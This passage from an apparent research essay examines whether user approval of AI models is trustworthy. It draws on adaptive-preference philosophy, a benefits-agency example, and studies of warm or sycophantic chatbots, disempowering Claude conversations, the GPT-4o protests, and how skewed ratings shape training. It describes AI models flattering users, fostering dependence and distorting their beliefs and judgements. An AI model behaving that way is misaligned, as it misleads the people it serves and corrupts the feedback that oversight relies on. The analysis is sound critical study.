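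The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Elster's account condemns too many preferences. Begon reports her as saying that most people give up their childhood career plans without quite knowing why, and nobody thinks this discredits their commitment to their adult jobs. Begon prefers Ben Colburn's narrower version, on which a preference is suspect only if its cause has to stay hidden from the person to keep working. A woman who finds that she gave up science because she had no talent can accept that explanation and carry on. If she finds that a sexist teacher wore down her confidence, she can't accept his opinion as her reason, so she must find another reason or change her mind. On Colburn's account, the claimant's preference is suspect if admitting "I like the assistant because the office closed" would embarrass them into reconsidering.

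**Sen and Nussbaum** are less interested in how a person's mind changed. The economist Amartya Sen described beggars, dominated housewives and the long-term unemployed who learn to take pleasure in "small mercies" in order to survive. Begon points out that many of these people, unlike the fox, aren't fooling themselves. They know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it. Their contentment still doesn't show that they are doing well. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, therefore starts from a list of central capabilities, or things people should be able to do and be, and keeps items on it even when many women have not wanted them for themselves.

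In this way, we would judge the claimant's case by what they can now do and disregard the five stars. Can they understand a decision, challenge it, and get the money in time to pay the rent? If the closure took away their only workable way to appeal, their contentment doesn't make up for that. If they can do all this as well as before, there is little to object to, even if their preference came from sour grapes.

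**Khader** defines adaptive preferences by combining a judgement about the person's life with a prediction about whether they would change their mind. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Serene Khader's 2011 book of that name, quotes her definition. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe that the person might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. The claimant's preference for a chat window over a waiting room probably isn't adaptive in this sense, because it doesn't threaten anyone's basic flourishing. Loyalty to an assistant would be adaptive if the assistant kept underpaying the claimant until they couldn't afford food, and if they would probably drop that loyalty once they had a decent alternative.

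Khader denies that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy. She regards them as agents who make reasonable choices among poor options, and thinks the harm lies in their deprivation. She worries that calling them non-autonomous would shift attention to their attitudes and encourage outsiders to talk them out of their values. The reviewer replies that this worry would be a good reason not to tell them they lack autonomy, but that it doesn't show the claim is false.

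**Enoch** thinks that some of these preferences lack autonomy because injustice shaped them. If the fox had been entitled to the grapes and Aesop had put them out of reach, the fox's new distaste for grapes would not be fully its own. The claimant's case therefore depends on whether the closure wronged them. If the agency ran out of money and provided a fair substitute, the preference is no less autonomous than the music lover's turn to philosophy. If the agency ignored the claimant's legal right to see a caseworker, the preference is less autonomous, and its autonomy decreases further if the injustice was graver or played a larger part in changing the claimant's mind.

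Enoch adds that the injustice has to cause the preference in the right way. Someone whose kidnapper locks them in a room with a piano may come out with a sincere love of playing, and that love is still their own. A claimant who discovered a useful assistant because an unlawful closure forced them to try it seems to be in much the same position.

Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) offers a harder counterexample. A self-reliant gay man in a violently homophobic society joins an activist group only because he can't defeat the oppression alone. In time he comes to value collective work for itself. Injustice produced this preference directly, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous. He also suspects that Enoch's test is circular, because it uses injustice to decide which preferences should count, while whether a society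 is unjust depends partly on whether it satisfies those preferences. This worry is serious when an agency shapes people into wanting exactly the service it offers, but less serious when someone can identify the injustice independently, for example by showing that the agency broke a law about access to caseworkers.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew proposes that exactly how a preference forms matters to consent. His example is Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Close attention to the child then changes how Holt sees parenthood. Pettigrew thinks Holt could fully consent to a second child, because the pressure forced Holt into contact with parenthood but left Holt to make up their own mind about it. He contrasts Holt with people who become self-denying because others punish them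 for wanting things. For them, really having the approved preference is safer than pretending to have it, because someone who is pretending might slip up.

A frightened claimant's praise could likewise start out false and become sincere, because sincere praise takes less effort and carries less risk. Pettigrew's account would count against the resulting preference for the assistant, but not against the preference of a claimant who came to like the assistant by paying attention to how it handled their letters.

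Enoch and Pettigrew mainly ask when we must respect a person's consent, whereas an agency that reads ratings also wants to know whether they are accurate. These questions can have different answers. If an unlawful closure pushed a claimant into finding a better service, the claimant's five-star rating would be accurate even though the closure was wrong.

### From adaptation to discounting

Someone who thinks the agency should discount the claimant's five stars could argue as follows.

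1. The closure restricted the claimant's options.
2. The restriction itself changed the claimant's preference, rather than anything they learned about the assistant.
3. A preference that changed in this way is poor evidence of how well the assistant serves the claimant.
4. The agency should therefore give the claimant's approval less weight.

Premise 1 is true, but it applies to almost everyone. Pettigrew notes that even the most privileged people face limited options and often come to prefer what is available. A programmer's favourite coding assistant is one of the few that exist. The claimant's love of the office also formed under constraint, when there was no assistant to compare it with. If a restricted choice were enough to discredit a preference, the agency would have to discount complaints about the closure as well as praise for the assistant. The argument therefore depends on premise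 2.

Premise 2 is hard to establish, and Khader describes three ways outsiders get it wrong. They may read a choice among bad options as a considered preference, as when an official concludes from high usage that claimants no longer want an office. They may also overlook a trade-off forced by circumstances. A claimant who puts up with the assistant's mistakes because using it lets them keep a daytime job still cares about accuracy. Or they may mistake difference for deprivation. A deaf claimant might prefer typing to struggling at a counter, and an official who regards conversation as the best form of service might wrongly attribute this preference to low expectations. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women? (2017)* argues that real adaptation is less common than many writers suggest. Poor women who seem reconciled to their lives may still prefer better conditions, even if they aren't pursuing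 them.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a related objection on behalf of disabled people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people estimate. Some philosophers and psychologists explain the gap by saying that disabled people have lowered their standards. Barnes replies that sceptics can't dismiss these reports by assuming that disability makes life worse, because that is the question at issue, so they need independent evidence. Similarly, a critic who is sure that caseworkers are better than software can't use that conviction to show that satisfied claimants have adapted.

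Barnes's argument doesn't show that satisfaction is always a reliable guide to wellbeing. The encyclopedia also describes a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, who found that in most studies disabled people rate their wellbeing somewhat lower than others do, and that people with certain disabilities rate it much lower. But he found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives. Stramondo argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (2021) that neither of the most common accounts of adaptive preferences supports a blanket claim that adaptation distorts disabled people's judgements. Begon warns against the opposite mistake of overlooking mistreatment because "no one complains".

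In the agency's case, Barnes's objection is strongest for claimants who have used both the office and the assistant. They know from experience how the two compare, which officials and critics don't, just as disabled people know what their own lives are like. The objection is weaker for new claimants, who never used the office and can only guess how the assistant compares with it.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner objects to premise 3. He argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and he separates the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal on reflection. Enoch agrees that adapting is often wise, and that under oppression it can be a way to survive. A claimant who has stopped missing a closed office is probably happier for it. But a sensible preference can still give little evidence about its object, because the relief of not missing the office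 raises the assistant's rating whether or not the assistant is any good.

Begon seems right that people may be reliable judges of their own wellbeing but unreliable judges of what others owe them. In her example, a disabled student decides not to apply to universities that exclude people like them. The choice is rational and may serve the student's interests, but their contentment with it doesn't show that the universities have treated them fairly. Similarly, the claimant's five-star rating is good evidence that they are content with the assistant today. It is much weaker evidence that they would be worse off if the office reopened, and it doesn't show that the agency was entitled to close the office.

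Enoch makes a similar point about consent. He thinks people usually consent to one thing rather than another, so someone who picks the best of several bad options hasn't agreed to having only those options. A claimant who prefers the assistant to paper forms hasn't thereby approved of losing the office, and even a perfectly autonomous five-star rating wouldn't settle whether they approve of that loss.

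The argument's last step, giving approval less weight because it is poor evidence, invites a charge of paternalism. If officials may discount what claimants say they like, they could substitute their own tastes, and the people they overrule will mostly be poor, disabled or otherwise easy to ignore. An official who wanted to scrap a popular assistant could call its popularity adaptive and never have to answer the people who use it.

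Several replies limit this danger without removing it. Discounting a rating as evidence doesn't license anyone to override the person who gave it. Enoch insists that a lack of autonomy isn't itself a reason to interfere, and that taking away a person's best remaining option without fixing what made the others so bad makes that person's situation worse. An agency would do this if it decided its claimants had adapted and switched off the assistant in response. Nussbaum reduces the problem by making capability the goal, so people can have an option without using it. The agency could reopen the office and let satisfied claimants stay with the assistant. Khader would have officials work out with claimants what a better service would be. The reviewer notes that Khader admits some people may still not prefer flourishing after such a discussion, and that these are the difficult cases for her theory.

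### Tests for adaptation

An agency can start by changing its question. Claimants who are resigned, habituated or really convinced all give high scores when asked "How satisfied are you?" Asking "If the office reopened tomorrow with the same staff and hours, which would you use?" separates the convinced claimants from the others. But the answers only record what claimants expect to do, and someone who has talked themselves out of missing the office will sincerely answer "the assistant".

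Restoring the lost option provides stronger evidence. Suppose 65 percent of claimants in towns without an office say they prefer the assistant. The agency then reopens offices in half of these towns, chosen at random. Six months later, the figure is still 65 percent where the offices stayed shut, but 55 percent where they reopened. On average, reopening an office lowered the share who prefer the assistant by ten percentage points. The table shows what we would expect from claimants with different histories.

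| How the claimant came to praise the assistant | Privately prefers it to the office now? | After the office reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | No | Returns, if it feels safe |
| Resignation | No | Returns |
| Habituation | No, but minds the assistant less | Probably returns, though habit may delay it |
| Learning | Yes | Stays with the assistant |
| Character planning | Yes | May stay or return |
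| Sour grapes | Yes | May stay or return |

A claimant who goes back may have adapted while the office was shut, but the reopened office may also have shorter queues or kinder staff than before. A claimant who stays may have learned that the assistant is better, or may have adapted so thoroughly that the preference persists even after the office reopens. Some will stay because they expect the agency to close the office again. If preferences fade when conditions improve, Khader's third condition is met, but this doesn't show that they ever conflicted with basic flourishing. It also wouldn't show whether the closure was unjust, which Enoch would need to know.

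The agency could also look at claimants who never lost the office. Suppose that in similar towns where it stayed open, only 40 percent prefer the assistant, 25 points fewer than where it closed. Some of that gap could come from learning, because people without an office had to use the assistant. To estimate how much, the agency could ask randomly chosen claimants in the towns with open offices to make one claim through the assistant, with the office available afterwards. If 55 percent of this group then prefer the assistant, experience accounts for about 15 points. The other 10 points would reflect the closure itself and any other differences between the towns. The 15 points may still include some habituation, and experiments on how use changes people's liking for AI would help to interpret them.

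Departures can distort this comparison, as they can any survey of current users. If a tenth of the claimants in the towns without an office gave up before the survey, and all of them preferred the office, departures alone would explain 6.5 points of the gap. The comparison also becomes impossible once every office has closed, because no one still has the choice. Claimants who joined after the closures can't replace the comparison group, even though they never lost an office, because they have known only one kind of service and may expect little from any other.

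A third approach is to ask claimants whether they endorse the way their preference arose. An interviewer could explain that people who lost their office rate the assistant more highly than people who kept theirs, and ask whether this changes the claimant's mind. One claimant might answer, "I only tried it because the office shut, but it explained my letter better than anyone had." That reason is independent of the closure, and on Colburn's account the preference would not count as adaptive. If another claimant insists that the queues were always terrible, although the agency's records show that they were short, that suggests sour grapes.

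Bruckner gives endorsement great weight. Enoch allows that a person can make a preference their own by endorsing it, perhaps only if they understand what was wrong with its origin. But he also describes a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who wholeheartedly endorses her desire to do so. Her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. People are also good at inventing reasons on the spot. Begon discusses someone who learns in therapy that stigma produced a preference but still insists that the real reason was different. The interviewer can make endorsement even less reliable, since a claimant who hears that their opinion may be a symptom could give it up out of embarrassment or cling to it out of pride.

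Barnes suggests looking for a clear disconnect between the preference and the rest of the person's life. A claimant who praises the assistant but dreads opening the chat, and misses deadlines to avoid it, would fit. Begon objects that people feel anxious about many things they really want, and that someone who has fully absorbed low expectations may feel no conflict at all. The agency can still learn from asking claimants what they managed to do, as well as how they feel. According to the encyclopedia, disabled people's testimony often describes what they do. It quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and described running a therapy practice, owning a home and taking a blender out to dinner with friends. If a claimant reports understanding a decision, correcting an error and getting the missing payment, the agency can check most of that account without deciding whether the claimant's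 standards have changed.

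## Evidence that using an AI system changes what users approve of

Reopening an office would help the agency find out how much the closure had changed claimants' minds, but the assistant's behaviour may have changed them too. Suppose the assistant praises how a claimant fills in forms and agrees with every complaint about the old caseworkers. After a year, the claimant sincerely prefers an assistant that agrees with them to one that points out their mistakes, which is an induced preference.

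An adaptive preference comes from a lack of options, whereas an induced preference comes from the system's behaviour. To tell them apart, a researcher can keep everyone's options the same and vary only the system's behaviour. If people's preferences then diverge, a lack of options can't be the reason. Outside an experiment the causes can mix, because a system's behaviour can make the alternatives look worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect in a three-week study. A claimant used to constant agreement from an AI system might find a good caseworker tiresome, even if the office had never closed.

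An induced preference can be good for the user. A claimant who has spent a year getting clear reasons for each decision may come to expect reasons from every office, and be better off for it. Whether to trust the preference depends on which behaviour produced it and whether that behaviour serves the user. But even a harmless change can give the operator more power. On Emerson's account, the more people want something, the more they depend on whoever controls it, so a system that makes its users want it more also makes them more dependent on the operator.

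### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

The best evidence of induced preference comes from an experiment on how warmly a chatbot behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how "relationship-seeking" Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, was. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its answers in one direction. The five settings ran from −1 to +1, and 0 left the model unchanged. At high settings it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and acted as if it was invested in the user. At low settings it was formal and impersonal.

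In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a setting, a type of topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered more questions a month later.

After each conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, the warm settings (above 0) scored 11 points higher for engagement than the cold ones (below 0), but by the twentieth session the lead was only 4 points. People getting bored with the warm model explains only about half of that change, because its engagement score fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold model's rose by 0.19.

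Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences after single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. A company that compared these models on the first day would have measured a lead almost three times as large as the lead after a month.

Warmth made almost no difference to ratings of helpfulness (0.2 points on average), and these ratings were stable over the month. If claimants reacted the same way, an agency would reward warmth by asking whether its assistant was engaging, but not by asking whether it was helpful.

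Each Friday, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This measure, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, averaged 6 points higher at the warm settings. It rose over the month at every setting, by about 1.9 points a week, and faster at the warmer ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. During the trial, participants' enjoyment and their sense that the model understood them both declined. The drop in enjoyment alone could also occur in a good friendship, where enjoyment fades as attachment grows.

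At the end, participants said how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. Those with warm models scored 5.8 points higher than those with cold ones, after adjusting for their initial answers. Participants were randomly assigned to models and had the same friends and rival chatbots available as before, so the model's behaviour must have caused the difference. This is an induced preference in the strict sense, although it is modest and concerns what people said they would do.

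It isn't clear how long the effect lasts. People who had only one session showed no such difference a month later, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that repeated use matters. But they answered a month after their last conversation, while those in the main trial answered on the day of theirs, so the effect in the main trial might also have faded after a month without the model.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) has a similar limitation. In two of its experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation, but they made that choice right after sharing.

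### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the model) and wanting (separation distress) changed over time. The table shows the share of participants with each combination of trends.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0 percent who wanted the model more while liking it less had a pattern that also occurs in addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. The figure covers every setting, including the coldest, and counts only the direction of each trend, so a slight drop in liking counts the same as a large one. For both reasons, it would be wrong to conclude that warm chatbots made 23 percent of people dependent.

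To estimate how much warmth added, Kirk and colleagues calculated a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For warm models compared with cold ones, the number was 23, which means a difference in risk of 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. The results would fit an increase in the share of people showing the pattern from about 21 percent with a cold model to 25 percent with a warm one, or about one more person in every 23. For people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, the number was 11. "Harm" is a strong word for this outcome, which consists of two trends in people's ratings and doesn't show that anyone's life got worse.

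The trial measured health separately and found no benefit from warmth. On a combined scale of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the average difference between warm and cold models was zero, with a 95 percent interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a very small average effect. Warmth made no clear difference to loneliness or social connection either. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that discussing policy helped people somewhat, rather than that discussing feelings harmed them, but Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

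Steering the model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic. In tests, it gave sycophantic answers 37 percent of the time at a setting of −1.5 and 89 percent at +1.5, slightly beyond the range used in the trials. Some of the effect on users may therefore come from agreement rather than friendliness. Appeal and attachment peaked around +0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models and found that the typical one released in 2025 was at about +0.28. Their evidence on users comes from one fairly small model and from paid UK adults who hadn't chosen it.

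### How far preferences move without any AI

People may change their minds after using an AI system for reasons unrelated to the system. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, with no AI advising them. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some had started to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others varied in ways that looked like inattention or chance.

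If 15 percent of an assistant's users change their answer to a moral question after a month of its advice, but 12 percent of similar people without the assistant also change theirs, the assistant accounts for only about 3 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues' comparisons between warm and cold models account for ordinary drift, since it affects both groups, but their figure of 23.0 percent doesn't, because nobody measured how often such trends arise by chance.

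Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion by testing each group separately. In a three-week experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people with a sycophantic chatbot increasingly used it for subjective personal questions. This trend was statistically significant, while the trend for people with a balanced chatbot was not. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends, so these results don't show that sycophancy led people to ask more of these questions.

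### The heaviest users

A system can strongly affect a few users without changing the average much. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never showed any given sign of it, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The top tenth showed such signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most users' habits barely changed over the following months, but a small group shifted, some towards more emotional use and some towards less.

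The team also surveyed 4,076 users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say that changes to its voice or personality would upset them, though only a minority in either group saw it as a friend.

In a 28-day trial with 981 people, the same team varied whether participants used text or one of two voice personalities, and what they talked about. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less with other people. The 10% who used it most became more emotionally dependent and socialised less.

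These results don't show that heavy use caused dependence, because participants decided how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, and people who were already becoming dependent may have used it more. The study also had no group without ChatGPT, and about 60 percent of the 2,539 people recruited didn't complete it. Among people who started out highly dependent, those with the more engaging voice became less dependent than those using text, which suggests that a more engaging system doesn't always make dependence worse.

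Even if heavy use is only a symptom, it affects approval signals. Suppose one user in a hundred has 20 times as many conversations as each of the others. That user accounts for 20 of every 119 conversations, or about 17 percent. If everyone rates the same share of their conversations, about 17 percent of the ratings will come from the heaviest 1 percent of users.

### Ratings of conversations that weaken users' judgement

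Warmth is fairly harmless in itself, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) asked in *Who's in Charge?* whether users also approve of behaviour that could undermine their judgement. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the team measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead to one of these outcomes.

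For example, an assistant might confirm a user's unfounded belief that colleagues are spying on them (reality distortion potential). It might call a user's partner "toxic" when the user has left that judgement to it (value judgement distortion potential). Or it might write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged (action distortion potential).

The team also looked for four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely:

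- **Authority projection:** the user treats the assistant as an authority whose judgement outranks their own.
- **Attachment:** the user forms a strong emotional bond with it.
- **Reliance and dependency:** the user needs it to get through ordinary days.
- **Vulnerability:** the user is in distress or crisis.

Claude Opus 4.5 classified about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic, severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Vulnerability was the most common severe amplifying factor, appearing in about 1 in 300 conversations, and each amplifying factor was associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate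 or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't only reflect people rating some topics more generously than others. Disempowerment potential also became more common among rated conversations over the year, though the team couldn't tell whether Claude, its users, or the kinds of conversation they rated had changed.

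The ratings differed when the transcript suggested that the risk had become real. The share of thumbs-ups fell well below the baseline where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but stayed above it where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

This contrast comes partly from how the team identified the cases. Signs of distorted actions and value judgements often included regret, such as a user saying of a message they had sent, "it wasn't me". Signs of false belief included a user telling Claude that it had opened their eyes. People who express regret will naturally give more thumbs-downs than people who express gratitude. The team found no case of a distorted value judgement becoming real in the 1.5 million conversations, so its figure for such cases in rated conversations may rest on few examples. Still, the result on false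 beliefs shows a basic limit of ratings, since users can't mark an assistant down for misleading them while they believe what it told them.

Sharma and colleagues also didn't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. Suppose 85 percent of conversations with disempowerment potential get a thumbs-up, compared with 80 percent overall. Users who ask for a verdict on their partner may be more generous raters, and perhaps 90 percent would have approved if Claude had helped them think through their own view instead. The published comparison can't rule this out. It does suggest that users seldom found the behaviour both obvious and unpleasant, since that would probably have lowered the ratings. The rating also covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked everything except the verdict.

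In a more direct comparison of answers in *LLMs as Oracles*, people chose a model's original answers over those of a retrained version when asked which they preferred at that moment. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version's answers more often, though not significantly more than half the time. Changing the question shifted their preferences even though the answers and available options stayed the same.

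### A test of the preference model

A model isn't necessarily trained directly on people's thumbs-ups, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model of the kind used in training. They used Claude to write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which answers supported disempowerment.

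The team used best-of-N sampling, in which a preference model scores N answers and picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N gives the scores more influence over the result, so if the model tended to score disempowering answers higher, they would become more common as N grew. For comparison, the team also simulated one preference model that always chose disempowering answers when it could and another that always avoided them.

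Selecting answers with Anthropic's standard preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, didn't substantially change the share that supported disempowerment. This is less worrying than the thumbs data would suggest, since a model that had only learned to predict thumbs-ups might have raised that share. But the standard model didn't substantially lower it either, although better answers were often available among the 32.

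The test used artificial conversations chosen to be difficult, and the judge sometimes classified similar answers differently or changed its verdict because an answer added a phrase like "but you know best". Random errors like these would make a real effect harder to see. Picking the best of 32 answers also optimizes for the scores much less strongly than a full training run does, so the result doesn't show how a model trained extensively on the same scores would behave.

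### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to the same model for sycophancy. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and the protests peaked around that date.

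The protesters were criticising OpenAI in public, so fear of the company is unlikely to explain their praise of GPT-4o. They probably meant the praise, even if some exaggerated for an audience. It remains unclear whether they were losing something of real value, an attachment, or both.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 13 percent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, 27 percent described attachment to it, and 6 percent described both. One person wrote that a companion called Rui wasn't Rui without GPT-4o.

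*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify a larger set of 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count under two headings, and most of them did.

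These posts came from 6,270 accounts. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so fewer than one user in 100,000 posted. We can learn from the posts why committed users wanted the model, but not how many users did.

Some of the anger was about losing the choice. In Lai's data, 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. Someone can object to a company removing a tool without notice even if the replacement is better, so not every protest post is evidence about GPT-4o's quality.

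The protesters may also have been wrong about what they missed. Many called the newer models "cold", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, concluded that the difference was not in empathy. If that is right, people either noticed a real difference and misdescribed it, or judged the new models harshly because they were grieving for the old one.

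To separate some of these explanations, researchers could give protesters GPT-4o and a newer model for several weeks, without labels and with the same memory of past chats. If people still preferred GPT-4o, the reason would be something in how it behaves. If they preferred it only when they could see its name, they would be attached to its identity. If their work suffered at first with the newer model but recovered after a month, the main loss would have been the disruption of switching.

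A preference for flattery would also survive this test, since people can enjoy flattery without knowing which model is flattering them. To find out whether using GPT-4o had created the preference, the researchers would need to recruit people who had never used it and randomly assign some of them to use it for a few months. If these people then chose GPT-4o in an unlabelled comparison more often than the others did, they would have learned to prefer its behaviour. Comparing existing fans with newcomers wouldn't be enough, since the fans may have stayed with GPT-4o because they already liked its style.

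Without such an experiment, the most plausible reading is that both explanations are true. Wu found that 63 percent of posts about personal support or a history of working together also mentioned trust or a relationship. A writer who has spent a year developing stories with one model may have lost a good collaborator and also be grieving for it.

### When users are right to approve

Some of this evidence looks alarming only if we assume that users are wrong to want what they want. Sharma and colleagues allow that their results might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't count deference as disempowering in itself. Patients reasonably defer to doctors. Someone writing a letter in a second language may ask for the exact words because they know what they want to say but not how to phrase it. A classifier given only the request for a script and the grateful reply could wrongly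 label this as a loss of judgement.

Anthropic also stresses that users actively ask for verdicts and scripts, and that Claude isn't pushing them towards a particular view. This counts against the idea that the assistant is manipulating passive users, but wanting an answer doesn't make the answer good. Someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative wants the truth, and an assistant that agrees after hearing only one side hasn't given them that. The user's thumbs-up is poor evidence that the advice was sound, though it is good evidence that they wanted advice. Doctors also have training and professional duties that justify some of the trust patients place in them. Trust in an assistant needs some other justification, and a high rating given before anyone has acted on the advice doesn't provide one.

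AI companionship can also be valuable. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions. Five had human partners, so for them the AI wasn't simply a substitute for a missing partner. About half linked the relationship to past trauma, and many said that being autistic or having ADHD was a key reason it worked for them. The participants volunteered from communities that support such relationships, and people who regretted theirs were less likely to be in those communities. But the participants know things about their own lives that an outside critic doesn't, as Barnes argued about disabled people.

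The lack of a health benefit in Kirk and colleagues' trial also doesn't show that people were wrong to enjoy a warm chatbot. A month of reading novels might not change anyone's depression score either, and nobody would conclude that readers are mistaken to like novels. This defense is harder to make for the people who came to like the model less and miss it more, because their own ratings are the reason for doubt. Even for them, the two trends don't show whether they would have been glad to stop or were still getting something they valued.

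## What happens when a model is trained on compromised approval

If the benefits agency trains its assistant on claimants' approval, errors in the ratings can change how the assistant behaves. The damage depends less on how inflated the ratings are overall than on whether some answers' ratings are inflated more than others.

### When pressure cancels out

Imagine that fear makes claimants more favourable to everything the assistant writes, by the same amount. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this adds a bonus, c, to every answer's score. The gap between two answers is then

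(u_A + c) − (u_B + c) = u_A − u_B

The bonus drops out, so claimants choose between answers as they would without fear, and a preference model learns the right gap.

The bonus does no harm in the next stage of training either. In the standard theory, reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β measures how strongly the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Adding the same bonus to every answer's reward multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. This holds even if some claimants are more frightened than others, as long as each claimant's fear adds the same bonus to both answers.

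Equal pressure still distorts absolute ratings. Suppose claimants privately score the assistant at 60 out of 100 but report 80 out of fear. In a neighbouring state that kept its offices open, people privately score a different assistant at 70 and report 70. An official comparing the reported scores would buy the worse system. The agency would make the same mistake if it compared this year's ratings with those from before it closed its own offices.

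Thumbs ratings also become less informative. Suppose half of claimants would freely approve of one answer and 90 percent of another, a gap of 40 points. A bonus of 1 on the formula's scale raises those figures to 73 and 96 percent, which narrows the gap to 23 points. The better answer still gets a higher approval rate, but the agency needs more ratings to detect the difference.

### When pressure favours one answer

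Suppose the agency has refused a claimant's benefit, and the claimant sees two explanations. Answer A says that the decision follows the rules and nothing more needs doing. Answer B explains the decision and how to appeal. Claimants privately prefer B, but a frightened claimant feels safer choosing A because choosing B might make them look like a troublemaker. This is differential pressure, where the pressure to approve is stronger for one kind of system behaviour than for another.

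Let the true gap, u_A − u_B, be −0.5. Without fear, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.38

If pressure is worth +1.0 for A, the gap becomes +0.5 and the probability rises to 0.62. When a share q of claimants feels this pressure, A's overall share of the choices is

0.38(1 − q) + 0.62q

A becomes the majority choice once q passes one half. The table also shows the effect of training if the assistant starts out giving the two answers equally often and β is 4.

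| Claimants under pressure | Choices won by A | Gap the preference model learns | Replies using A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | −0.50 | 12% |
| 25% | 44% | −0.25 | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 56% | +0.25 | 73% |
| 100% | 62% | +0.50 | 88% |

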